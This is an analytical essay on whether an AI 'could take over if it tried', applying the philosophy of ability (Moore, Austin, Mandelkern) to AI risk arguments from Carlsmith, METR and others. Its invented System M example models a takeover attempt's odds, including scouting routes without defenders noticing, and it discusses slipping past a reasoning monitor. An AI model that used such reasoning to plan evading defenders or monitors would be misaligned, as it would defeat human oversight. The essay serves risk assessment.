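# Could an AI Take Over If It Tried? Ability, Counterfactuals and Hindsight

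## The claim that an AI could take over if it tried

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems disempower humanity, meaning that people lose the ability to direct what happens in the world and cannot regain it. No takeover has happened, but writers on AI risk still make claims about takeover by particular systems at particular dates. One of the most common, called the takeover claim here, is that a given AI, or set of AIs, could disempower humanity at a given time if it tried.

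Philosophers have been analyzing "could" and "if it tried" since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and they still disagree about both. Their disagreement matters here because people draw important conclusions from the claim that an AI could take over if it tried. Some use the claim to mark the point from which an AI's goals have to be right. Some go further and date humanity's loss of control to the first moment the claim is true, even if no AI does anything then. And developers who want to show that a current model is safe often argue that it lacks the capabilities it would need to cause a catastrophe.

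In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the AI company Anthropic makes eight claims in its case about misalignment, meaning AI goals or behaviour that diverge from what people intend. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claims about how the models are inclined to behave come later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Catastrophic harm covers more than takeover, but the reasoning is similar, since what the models would choose matters less as long as they can't do much.

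According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading developers now test new models for capabilities that could help an AI undermine human control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to make and maintain copies of itself. The report distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control erodes. The takeover claim is about active loss of control, in which an AI tries to take over.

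### Carlsmith's argument about first critical tries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) explains in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* why the takeover claim might matter so much. He starts from the familiar worry that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

Calling an action a critical try proves little by itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, in a sense, because they assume the water contains no deadly poison and couldn't learn from the mistake if they were wrong. Nobody worries about this, because the assumption is almost certainly true. The worry about AI therefore needs a more specific basis, and Carlsmith uses the notion of a decisive strategic advantage, which roughly means being in a position to kill or disempower all humans if one tries.

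The argument then has two steps.

1. At some point someone will build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If it chose to try to take over, it would succeed.
2. At that point the AI has to be such that it does not choose to try, even though it could.

The first critical try is the first point at which step 1 is true. Before then, an attempt by that AI to take over would fail, so people are safe from takeover by it whatever it wants. From then on, their safety depends on how the AI makes its choices. Carlsmith describes this as people starting to bank on the AI's motivations.

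Reaching the point where an AI could take over need not mean disaster. The AI may have no inclination to try, in which case nothing happens, and possibly no one notices that the point was reached. Carlsmith calls step 1 "not obvious" and argues that people should work to make it false by keeping the rest of the world strong enough, relative to each AI, that no single system could win. The essay also covers groups of AIs that act together, or merely at about the same time. Relying on incapacity carries its own risk, because if a developer deploys a model on the ground that it couldn't do harm even if it tried, the deployment is a critical try with respect to that claim.

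In a footnote to the essay, Carlsmith concedes that being able to take over isn't really a yes-or-no matter, since any attempt succeeds with some probability. There may be no particular point at which an AI "gets" a decisive strategic advantage, only a succession of systems, "each increasingly likely to succeed at takeover if they went for it". This complicates the two-step argument, which needs a first such point.

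Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a similar line, with more alarm, in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period in which no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. "After" is the period in which some superintelligence, or set of them, could do so if it preferred to. Developers can only test their methods Before, but need them to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. If Bob first served as mock dictator of a town and committed no abuses, that would be little evidence of what he would do with a real army, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job.

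The comparison is fair as a point about testing, but it adds a condition. In the same passage, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the earlier AI as not "correctly perceiv[ing] itself as having a realistic option" of killing everyone. An AI could overlook a route to power that is open to it, or believe in one that doesn't exist. Carlsmith's rough definition covers only what would happen if the AI tried, not what the AI believes about its chances.

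### Four sentences that are easy to confuse

Public discussion tends to slide between these:

- The AI will take over.
- The AI might take over.
- The AI could take over if it tried.
- The AI would probably succeed if it tried.

"Will" is a forecast, which is false if the AI never tries to take over. "Might" is much weaker and usually means only that the speaker can't rule a takeover out, so it can change from true to false as the speaker learns more, even if the AI stays the same. "Could if it tried" describes the AI and its situation, and is compatible with complete confidence that the AI will never try. Airline passengers, for example, know that the pilot could crash the plane, but they board anyway because they trust the pilot not to want to. "Would probably succeed" means that the odds of success are presumably better than even, whereas "could" doesn't specify the odds.

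Whether an AI could take over if it tried is a different question from how likely it is to take over. The probability that an AI takes over by making an attempt equals the probability that it tries multiplied by its chance of success if it tries. An AI with a 0.001 chance of trying and a 0.9 chance of success if it does would probably succeed if it tried, but the probability of a takeover is only 0.0009. Few people would say that a reckless AI that is certain to try, but has a 0.01 chance of succeeding, could take over in the sense that alarms Carlsmith, yet its probability of takeover is about eleven times as high.

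METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). Evidence about motive bears on whether an AI will take over, but not directly on whether it could.

Headlines can make a claim about ability look like a forecast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. This is a guarded claim about a possible future ability, and it concerns taking over the internet rather than humanity. Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could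 ‘take over the entire Internet’*, omits "be capable of" from its headline, which a reader could easily take as a forecast. Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, then reported experts' doubts that the scenario was feasible. Those doubts are about the agents' ability and would apply however hostile the agents were.

People dispute the larger claim about humanity on the same ground. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists the difficulty of alignment and whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as separate open questions. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) accepts that agents escaping their test environments and hacking companies deserve serious concern, but thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force because seizing that kind of power is much harder than many suppose.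 Someone who believes an AI would want to take over could still agree with Steckler.

### Counterfactuals and possible worlds

The claim that an AI could take over if it tried is a conditional about an attempt that, as far as anyone knows, is not happening. Philosophers call this kind of conditional a counterfactual. It describes what would happen, or would have happened, if something not known to be true were true. The name is slightly misleading, because the condition may turn out to be true.

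The standard example is a match that nobody ever strikes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "If someone had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of an ordinary dry match in an ordinary room. But a struck match lights only if there is oxygen, the head is dry, the wind is light, and other conditions hold. Anyone who accepts the sentence assumes these conditions without mentioning them. If we add to the if-part that the room contained no oxygen, the sentence becomes false.

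The most popular account of how this works, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, uses the idea of a possible world, which is a complete way that things could be. The actual world is one of them. In others, someone strikes the match. In some of these, the room is as it actually is and someone picks up the match, while in others a wizard has put a spell on it. The far-fetched worlds are irrelevant to what would have happened. On this account, "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit" is true when the match lights in all the *closest* worlds where someone strikes it, meaning those that differ least from the actual one. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity, and critics have challenged Lewis on what kind of similarity counts.

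A claim that something would have happened is therefore a strong one. If the match is slightly damp, so that it lights in some of the closest worlds and fizzles in others, it is not true that it would have lit. Many philosophers would say only that it might have lit.

The takeover claim fits the same pattern. When an AI makes no attempt to take over, asking what would happen if it tried means looking at the worlds most like ours in which it does try, and seeing whether humanity ends up disempowered there. The answer depends heavily on what those worlds share with ours, such as the security measures, the people on watch and the gaps in the AI's knowledge. These conditions are the counterpart of the oxygen, and people who make the takeover claim seldom list them.

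### General and specific ability

"Could" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates this with two tennis players. One stands at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other has had the same training and has served many times, but she is miles from any court and has no racquet. Both can serve in the sense that they have the general ability, which a person can have even when her present circumstances prevent her from using it. Only the player on the court also has the specific ability, which means she can serve then and there.

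Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one proposal, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity, which is close to how METR pairs means with opportunity. On another, having a general ability means having the specific ability across some range of circumstances. Whether a system has the general ability then depends heavily on which circumstances are included. If they are generous enough, with every defender asleep and every password available, quite modest systems would have a "general ability" to take over, and saying so would tell us almost nothing about the danger.

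The takeover claim names a time, and a decisive strategic advantage is a position an agent is in, so both concern specific ability. The entry on abilities also describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which an agent has because of its internal make-up, and wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates share all their narrow abilities. Copies of one AI model are about as close to exact duplicates as agents get, but a copy on an isolated computer and a copy with full access to a company's network may be able to do very different things today. A laboratory test of the model mostly gives evidence about the narrow abilities its copies share.

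### System M

An invented case will make these distinctions easier to handle. Call the system M, and suppose that in May an attempt by M to take over would succeed only if three things all went its way:

| What the attempt needs | Chance |
|---|---|
| M carries out its own part correctly | 0.9 |
| Defenders do not respond in time | 0.8 |
| M picks the open one of two routes, without knowing which it is | 0.5 |

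The three are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, so M's chance of success given an attempt is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. They are unlikely to be independent in a real attempt, since a blunder by the AI would presumably help the defenders respond.

That figure doesn't show whether M *will* take over, because it contains no information about whether M will try. It does show that M would probably not succeed, since an attempt would fail 64 times in 100. But people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about whether M *could* take over in May if it tried. Some might say yes, because one of the routes was open and nothing stopped M from taking it. Others might say no, because M had no idea which route that was, and being able to do something takes more than roughly a one in three chance of succeeding.

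What does it mean to say in May that M could take over if it tried? Is the claim already true or false before M tries anything, or only afterwards, or never if M doesn't try? If it was true in May, is that when humanity lost control?

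## Ability as what would happen if one tried

On an old and still popular view, an agent is able to do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. It claims both that anyone who would do the thing if they tried is able to do it, and that anyone who is able to do it would do it if they tried. A counterexample to either claim refutes the analysis. If the analysis is right, M could take over in May if and only if M would take over in May if it tried.

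### From Hume to Austin

The idea goes back to Hume. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, he argued that the long quarrel over free will had "turned merely upon words". He thought liberty was the power to act or not to act, as one's own will decides, so that we may stay still or move if we choose to. Hume called this "hypothetical liberty", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* explains, and he thought everyone had it except prisoners in chains.

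The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form in his *Ethics* (1912). He imagined someone who could have walked a mile in 20 minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five. The person did neither, so his actions can't explain the difference. Moore suggested that the difference is in what the person would have done if he had chosen to. A determinist, who believes that earlier causes fix everything that happens, can accept this, because a different choice would have been a different cause. According to *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020), this helped make the conditional analysis a default view among philosophers of free will.

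In *Ifs and Cans*, J. L. Austin (1956) objected that Moore had replaced "could have if I had chosen" with "would have if I had chosen", which means something different. From "If I run, I pant" we can infer that if I am not panting I am not running, but we can't infer that I am panting. "I can if I choose" doesn't allow the first kind of inference but does allow the second, since it implies that I can, whether I choose to or not. Austin compared it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", which implies that the biscuits are there whether or not you want them.

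The two kinds of "if" sentence are also easy to confuse in claims about AI takeover. "The AI could take over if it tried" resembles the sentence about the biscuits, because anyone who accepts it also accepts, without any condition, that the AI could take over. "If the AI tried to take over, it would succeed" is an ordinary conditional, and nobody infers from it that the AI will succeed. Carlsmith uses both in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He defines one kind of decisive strategic advantage as a case where some AI "could take over if it tried", and he begins his argument with the claim that the AI would succeed if it chose to try. Treating the two as equivalent means accepting the conditional analysis.

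Austin saw some appeal in a view similar to Moore's, on which being able to do something means that one will succeed if one tries. But in a footnote he wrote that this view had "plausibility, but no more", and gave a counterexample that philosophers still discuss.

### Ability as possibility

The main rival to the conditional analysis treats ability as a kind of possibility. On this view, an agent can do something if and only if it does it in at least one possible world that matches ours in certain respects, usually the agent's physical and mental traits and its surroundings. A penguin can't fly, because it doesn't fly in any world where it keeps its actual body. Jaster calls the view possibilism and reports that it is the default among logicians and linguists, who came to study ability while looking for a general account of words like "can" and "must".

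Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) show in *Agentive Modals* why possibilism is too weak. Jo needs a bullseye to win a game of darts, and her small daughter Susie, who hardly ever hits the board, begs to throw instead, saying she "can hit the bullseye". Nothing about Susie's arm or the room rules out a bullseye, so possibilism makes her claim plainly true, but most people would hesitate to accept it. The conditional analysis explains the hesitation, because "if Susie tried to hit the bullseye, she would" isn't clearly true either.

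A possibilist might exclude Susie's bullseye by counting only normal worlds, but that would also exclude things she can do. She can obviously say "The world is everything that is the case", though this would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting a bullseye. The difference seems to be that she would manage the sentence if she tried.

The weakness is worse for AI. An AI acts on the world through its outputs, such as messages, code and commands. If it is connected to the outside world, there may well be some sequence of outputs that would lead to a takeover by including the right passwords, exploiting undiscovered flaws and sending the most persuasive messages to the right people. A random text generator has some chance of printing that sequence. Its chance of printing a given twelve-character password, with 94 characters to choose from, is about 1 in 5 × 10²³. The chance of printing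 the whole sequence is far smaller, but it isn't zero. On the possibility analysis, then, a random text generator with an internet connection could take over the world, so the analysis can't identify the point at which people start to depend on an AI's motives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities points out that the conditional analysis is itself a possibility analysis with a demanding condition, which is that the world must be the closest one in which the agent tries. The two analyses are therefore more alike in form than they look, and the dispute between them is about which worlds count.

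There is also some evidence from how people talk about chances. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, imagines a basketball coach wondering whether to send on Ginger, who makes 10% of her free throws. There is a 20% chance that Ginger will be sent on, so the chance that she *will* make a free throw is 2%. But if the coach asks for the chance that Ginger *can* make one, the natural answer is 10%. Possibilism would put it close to 100%, since it is surely possible for her to score. Mandelkern proposes a general rule, which holds by default but has exceptions:

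Pr(S can do X) = Pr(S does X | S tries to do X)

The right-hand side is the chance that S does X given that S tries, which for takeover is the chance of success given an attempt. The evidence for the rule isn't strong, since it consists of Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, but the basketball answer is hard to dispute. He also uses such judgments to argue, more controversially, that an agent can be able to do something by sheer luck.

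### Three cases against the conditional analysis

In Austin's footnote, he misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions "as they precisely were", not in better ones. The conditional analysis implies that he couldn't have. No world is more like the actual world than itself, so when someone actually tries, the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, and in that world Austin missed the putt.

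A defender can answer that Austin had the general ability to hole short putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one. This reply is consistent and explains why he was annoyed, but it rejects his own claim, which he insisted was about that very putt. Anyone who gives the same reply about AI has to say that a system whose takeover attempt narrowly failed couldn't have taken over on that occasion, even if similar attempts would succeed nine times in ten.

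Past-tense claims about ability need extra care because they can imply that the action happened. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, discuss sentences such as "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which on one common reading implies that Luc did lift it. Some readers could therefore take "M was able to take over in May" to imply that M did take over.

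The distinction between general and specific ability doesn't solve the problem of the lift. In Mandelkern's version, Susie is in a lift and doesn't know that the wires for the second- and third-floor buttons are crossed. If she tries to go to the second floor, she will end up on the third, so the conditional analysis implies that she can't go to the second floor. But she will go there if she presses the button for the third. The analysis therefore makes it true that she might go to the second floor but can't, which sounds contradictory.

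Crossed wires also cause a problem for the conditional analysis of what someone can't avoid. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine John in a lift with only two buttons, for the first floor and the basement, whose wires have been swapped. If John tries to avoid the first floor, he presses the basement button and arrives at the first floor. If he tries to avoid the basement, he presses the first-floor button and arrives at the basement. On the conditional analysis, John can't avoid going to the first floor and also can't avoid going to the basement, which is absurd, because he will go to only one of them.

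In the breathing case, David is healthy, so he can breathe normally for the next five minutes. But if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and do it oddly. Mandelkern and colleagues admit that not everyone shares their judgment about this case, but the lift case supports a similar point without relying on that judgment.

An AI could resemble Susie or David. Suppose a monitor reads an AI's written reasoning and shuts the AI down as soon as a plan to seize power appears. A deliberate attempt to take over would fail, but the AI might still gain control of the systems people depend on while trying to do something else, such as securing a large network against every possible intruder. The conditional analysis implies that this AI could not take over, and a safety team that relied on that conclusion would be making a mistake.

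One proposed repair is to measure closeness differently for sentences about ability than for ordinary conditionals. Mandelkern and colleagues reject it, rightly. To get the putt right, the new measure would have to make some other world more like the actual world than the actual world is. And once closeness no longer answers to our judgments about conditionals, the analysis doesn't predict anything. (Keith Lehrer's case of a man whose phobia stops him from even trying to take a piece of red candy raises a separate problem, about attempts an agent can't make.)

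### The act conditional analysis

The repair that Mandelkern and colleagues prefer lets the agent try something other than the thing in question. They call it the act conditional analysis. Let *w* be the world we are describing, and let *f*(S tries to do A, *w*) be the closest world to *w* in which S tries to do A. The conditional analysis is then:

S can do X at *w* if and only if S does X at *f*(S tries to do X, *w*).

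The act conditional analysis adds a set 𝒜 of actions that are "practically available" to S:

S can do X at *w* if and only if there is some action A in 𝒜 such that S does X at *f*(S tries to do A, *w*).

For an agent to be able to do X, there has to be something it could try that would result in X, whether or not it is X itself. Susie can get to the second floor because she could try going to the third, and that would take her to the second. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to get on with some work.

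Austin's putt is harder for the analysis to explain. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a skilled golfer, Jones, who misses because a freak gust of wind blows his ball off course. He would have made the shot if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree, so it seems true that he was able to make it. The same isn't true of a poor golfer, who would probably have missed wherever he aimed, so the analysis still takes skill into account. But Austin's putt was short and there was no gust. For misses caused by inattention, Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that the player may not really have tried the exact, demanding action that would have worked. This is the weakest of their replies, because almost any failure could be redescribed as a failure to try the right thing.

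Much now depends on which actions are available. Mandelkern and colleagues think this varies with the context, and they offer only a rough guide. An action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing X, or of not doing X, which normally means knowing that it is one. In their example, a plane is falling, and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot while the others ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot and Lizzie answers "I can!", they will have every right to be angry when they learn that she doesn't know which button it is.

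But in a version of the case where the right button wins a prize, a bystander who knows the answer could truly say that Lizzie can win, since she just has to push the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call this the objective reading, which takes into account all the relevant facts of her situation. The subjective reading, which they regard as the default, takes into account only what she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to give the takeover claim a subjective reading when they describe an AI that correctly perceives a realistic option of killing everyone.

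Critics complain that this leaves ability partly unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "practically available" is already a notion of ability, and that the analysis doesn't explain what makes an action available to one person and not to another. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that all such accounts take for granted the ability to perform basic actions, and they doubt that any conditional account will succeed. This seems a fair complaint about the metaphysics of ability, but it matters less for takeover, where nobody doubts that an AI can send a message or run a command, and the open question is what would follow if it did. The lack of a firm rule for listing the options matters more.

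### Lottery tickets and autopilot buttons

Mandelkern's lottery example shows how much the list of options can change the answer. Louise has enough money for one ticket in a lottery with a thousand numbers. What is the chance that she can win? One natural answer is one in a thousand, which is her chance of winning if she buys a ticket. Another is that it's certain, because she can buy any ticket she likes, including the winning one.

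The conditional analysis gives only the first answer and possibilism only the second. The act conditional analysis gives both, depending on how Louise's options are described. If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the chance that one of them would lead to a win is one in a thousand. If her options are to buy ticket 1, ticket 2 and so on up to 1,000, it is certain that one of them would.

This flexibility creates a problem. Jim is faced with ten buttons, and button seven, though he doesn't know it, turns on the autopilot. The chance that he can turn it on is 0.1 if his option is simply to press a button, and 1 if pressing each particular button is an option. Both answers sound reasonable. But the options could also be divided in other ways:

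| Jim's options | Chance that one of them would turn on the autopilot | Do people hear this reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 0.1 | Yes |
| Press an odd button, or press an even one | 0.2 | No |
| Press one or two, three or four, and so on | 0.5 | No |
| Press one, press two, and so on | 1 | Yes |

The 0.5 arises because only the pair containing button seven could work, and Jim would have an even chance of pressing the right button in that pair. Nobody seems to understand "Jim can turn on the autopilot" this way, which Mandelkern admits is "a real challenge" to the act conditional analysis. He suggests that people divide options either as coarsely or as finely as they can, though he concedes that this suggestion is extremely vague. In support, he notes that the plain statement that some action would turn on the autopilot if Jim tried it also seems to have only the 0.1 and 1 readings.

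Another of Mandelkern's examples shows how having more options can raise the probability even when no option is better than the others. Ann wants a club and may draw one card from either of two shuffled decks. Each deck gives her a 1/4 chance. The chance that at least one deck would give her a club is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, but many people in Mandelkern's informal polling put it at 1/4. He isn't sure whether the analysis is wrong or people reason badly about such sentences.

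The gap can be very large. An AI might have twenty independent plans for taking over, each with a 5% chance of working, and time to try only one. If there is a fact about how each plan would turn out, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The AI's chance of success is still 5%, because it can't tell which plans would work.

### M's options

System M is in Jim's position, but with two routes instead of ten buttons. Suppose that M has a single option in May, which is to attempt takeover. It has to pick a route without knowing which is open, so the chance that it could take over is 0.36, as before. Now suppose that each route is a separate option. M would get through the open route if it carried out its own part correctly and the defenders were slow, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other route is useless, so the chance that some option would lead to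 takeover is also 0.72. For Jim the corresponding chance is 1, but M could still blunder or be caught on the open route.

The following argument easily leads from the lower figure to the higher one: M can take the left route and M can take the right route, and one of them is open, so M can take the open route, which leaves out the 0.5. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss an argument of this form about Lizzie's buttons and regard it as valid. On their account, mentioning the particular buttons changes which actions count as available. Someone who argues this way about M hasn't learned anything new about it.

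A risk assessor estimating the probability of a takeover in May should use 0.36 as the chance that an attempt would succeed, assuming M can't find out which route is open. If M has a 0.01 chance of trying, the probability of takeover is 0.0036. Using 0.72 would double that, even though M would still have to guess the route. The higher figure is useful for showing how much of the protection depends on M's ignorance, which a single leaked document could end.

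The chance could rise above 0.72, and even approach 1, if every exact sequence of outputs counted as an option, because some sequence might avoid all of M's mistakes and also get past the defenders. The same would be true of far weaker systems, since any model that can copy text would produce a given sequence if it tried to. The random text generator is excluded because it has no knowledge and so no available actions. But a model that could understand the sentence "this sequence would work" might qualify on an objective reading, if the facts of its situation may include the fact that the sequence would work. Mandelkern's suggestion about coarse and fine options doesn't solve this problem, because an AI's finest options are its individual outputs. For assessing risk, it is better to count only plans that the AI could identify using information it has or could get.

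That makes it important whether M could learn which route is open. Suppose M can investigate before it acts. Let *q* be the chance that it finds the open route, and *d* the chance that the defenders notice it looking and shut it down. If M goes unnoticed, it has a 0.72 chance of success when it has found the route and 0.36 when it has to guess, so its overall chance is:

(1 − *d*) × [0.72*q* + 0.36(1 − *q*)] = 0.36 × (1 + *q*) × (1 − *d*)

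| Chance of finding the open route (*q*) | Chance of being noticed (*d*) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

In the last row, M would do better to guess than to look first. In the rows where looking raises its chances, M could choose the plan "look first, then go" without knowing any hidden fact, so the higher figure holds even on the subjective reading. A competent system that tried to take over would arguably look first too, in which case 0.36 was the wrong answer to the original question. A test that gave M one blind attempt would underestimate its ability.

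Mandelkern and colleagues note that a claim about ability can involve both the time when an agent has the ability and the time when it acts. Suppose M can start looking for the open route in May but won't find it until June, and nothing else changes. Its chance of taking over in May stays at 0.36. But if M is certain to find the route without being noticed, then in May it already has a 0.72 chance of taking over in June.

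## What counts as trying, for one AI or for many

Keith Lehrer imagines that someone offers him a bowl of small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his arm and the bowl is within reach, so he would take one if he chose to. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he is able to take one. But he can't choose to, and so, he writes, he is "utterly unable to touch one".

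Austin's putt suggested that satisfying the conditional isn't necessary for being able to do something, and Lehrer's case suggests that it isn't sufficient either. Susan Wolf gives another example, in which someone attacked on a dark street would scream if she chose to, but is too paralyzed by fear even to consider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the objection as a question about a person S and an action A: "but could S try to A?"

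AI companies are trying to produce something similar on purpose. Anthropic sets "hard constraints" on high-stakes behaviour that its Claude models should never engage in. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Suppose a future system has all the skill and access a takeover would need, but this kind of training has worked so well that no instruction, argument or change in its circumstances would ever lead it to try. Is it able to take over but unwilling, or is it unable?

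### Able but unwilling, or unable

Kadri Vihvelin would presumably call the system able. She says that Wolf's victim "knows how to scream; she doesn't have laryngitis". Vihvelin thinks the victim has the ability to scream but lacks the ability to *bring herself* to scream, and that we confuse the two.

*Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund 2011) defends a similar view for a different reason. Critics of egalitarian theories of justice often object that people are too selfish to live up to them. If nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, and people who can't bring themselves to do something can't do it, then selfishness becomes an excuse. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his garbage by the roadside because he is too selfish to bring himself to dispose of it properly. It would be silly for Bill to argue that he therefore needn't stop. Estlund proposes instead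 that a person is able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. On this account, an uncaring man can help his neighbour even if he is certain never to try.

But Estlund sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, so he doesn't claim that Lehrer can take the candy. He points out that threats and incentives can often overcome what looks like an inability to bring oneself to act. A large enough fine, for example, would probably change Bill's behavior. The perfectly trained AI is more like Lehrer than Bill, because we assume that nothing would change its behavior.

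A third possibility is moral incapacity. Williams (2010), in *Moral incapacity*, discusses what we mean when we say, usually as praise, that someone "could not" act in a certain way. This incapacity expresses the person's values rather than obstructing them. As *Moral incapacity and deliberation* explains, Williams distinguishes it from psychological incapacity by its connection with deliberation, and Martin Luther's claim that he could do no other may be an example. An AI that considered taking over and always rejected the idea on reflection would resemble Luther, while one whose training stopped the idea from ever coming up would be more like Wolf's victim.

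The best argument for "unable" is in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity* (2016). Southwood and Gilabert ask there what Vihvelin's "bringing oneself" to act means. It might mean acting on a choice reached by deliberating. If so, Vihvelin is right that Wolf's victim could be unable to bring herself to scream and still be able to scream, because she might scream spontaneously. But then the conditional analysis must also be about deliberate choices, and it gets other cases wrong. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you come through the door, you may be able to catch it, even though it would hit the vase behind you if you stopped to deliberate.

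Alternatively, "bringing oneself" to act might involve any kind of choice, including the split-second kind that every intentional action needs. Someone who can't choose to scream, in this sense, has no route left to screaming, and it is hard to see how she could still be able to scream. Vihvelin could insist that the victim still has this ability. But we say that the victim can't *bring herself* to scream for the same reason, that every route is blocked. If blocked routes don't remove her ability to scream, they shouldn't remove her ability to bring herself to scream either.

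Other repairs don't clearly help. Donald Davidson thought the if-part shouldn't contain a verb like "try", because we can always ask whether the person could do that. He proposed that someone can do a thing intentionally if desires and beliefs that made it reasonable would lead them to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Lehrer's man is incapable of having the desire. Schlosser's *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended* gives a conditional account of the ability to choose as well as the ability to act. Any such account has to avoid a regress in which being able to act requires being able to try, which requires being able to try to try.

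In ordinary speech, "unable" reasonably describes Lehrer and perhaps the AI. For the takeover claim, however, "able but unwilling" is better. Otherwise, an AI that was safe only because of its training would count as unable to take over, and we would lose Carlsmith's distinction between relying on an AI's weakness and relying on its motives.

It still matters how firmly the AI is unwilling. Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, argues against Estlund that it matters whether Bill could have changed. If no amount of effort or anti-dumping classes would have broken Bill's habit, it is less obvious that he still has a duty to stop. Southwood is writing about duties, but a similar distinction applies to training. A refusal that a thief could remove from a stolen copy in an afternoon protects much less than one that would survive months of work, even if neither AI would ever try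 to take over when left alone.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis of model abilities

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* is the most detailed attempt to apply the conditional analysis to AI. Roughly, they think a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They focus on large language models but intend the account to apply more widely.

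Harding and Sharadin start from the point that a model's successes and failures can both mislead us about what it can do. A program that outputs random words will occasionally get an answer right, and a capable model may fail because of the wording of the prompt. A model can also succeed reliably for the wrong reason, such as having memorised the test questions during training. Harding and Sharadin compare this last case with Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has seen all of these vases before, with their labels.

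The full definition needs two technical terms. A *query* is one instance of a task, such as adding 23 and 34, together with a standard for success. The *background conditions* are everything about the test apart from the model itself, including the style of prompt, the method for picking each word of the output and any filters. The definition is then:

M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, reliably across queries for X, M succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

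Harding and Sharadin count a model's output as an attempt at X if it is "best explained by its being directed at doing X." They don't assume that the model has a will or intentions. An output is an attempt at addition, for example, if the explanation that it is directed at adding predicts what the model would do in other circumstances better than rival explanations, such as that the model is guessing. An attempt needn't succeed, so a model that always failed to carry the one would still be trying to add.

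They propose a test with two parts. If an output is an attempt at X, then changing the input in a way that matters to X should change the output, and changing it in a way that doesn't matter to X should leave the output alone. They apply this to three prompts, all of which get the answer 57:

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | Answer changes to 58 | Answer stays at 57 | Adding |
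| The same, after an instruction to output 57 whatever the question | Answer stays at 57 | Answer stays at 57 | Repeating a number |
| The same, after an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Answer probably changes | Answer probably changes | Picking at random |

Only the first 57 is evidence that the model can add. The second prompt fails the first part of the test because the answer doesn't depend on the numbers to be added, and the third fails the second part because the answer is likely to change even when the sum doesn't.

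Evaluators can then test a capability as follows:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Run the queries under several sets of background conditions.
3. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs were attempts, and discard the rest.
4. Conclude that the model is able to do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeded when it tried. Otherwise, conclude that it isn't.

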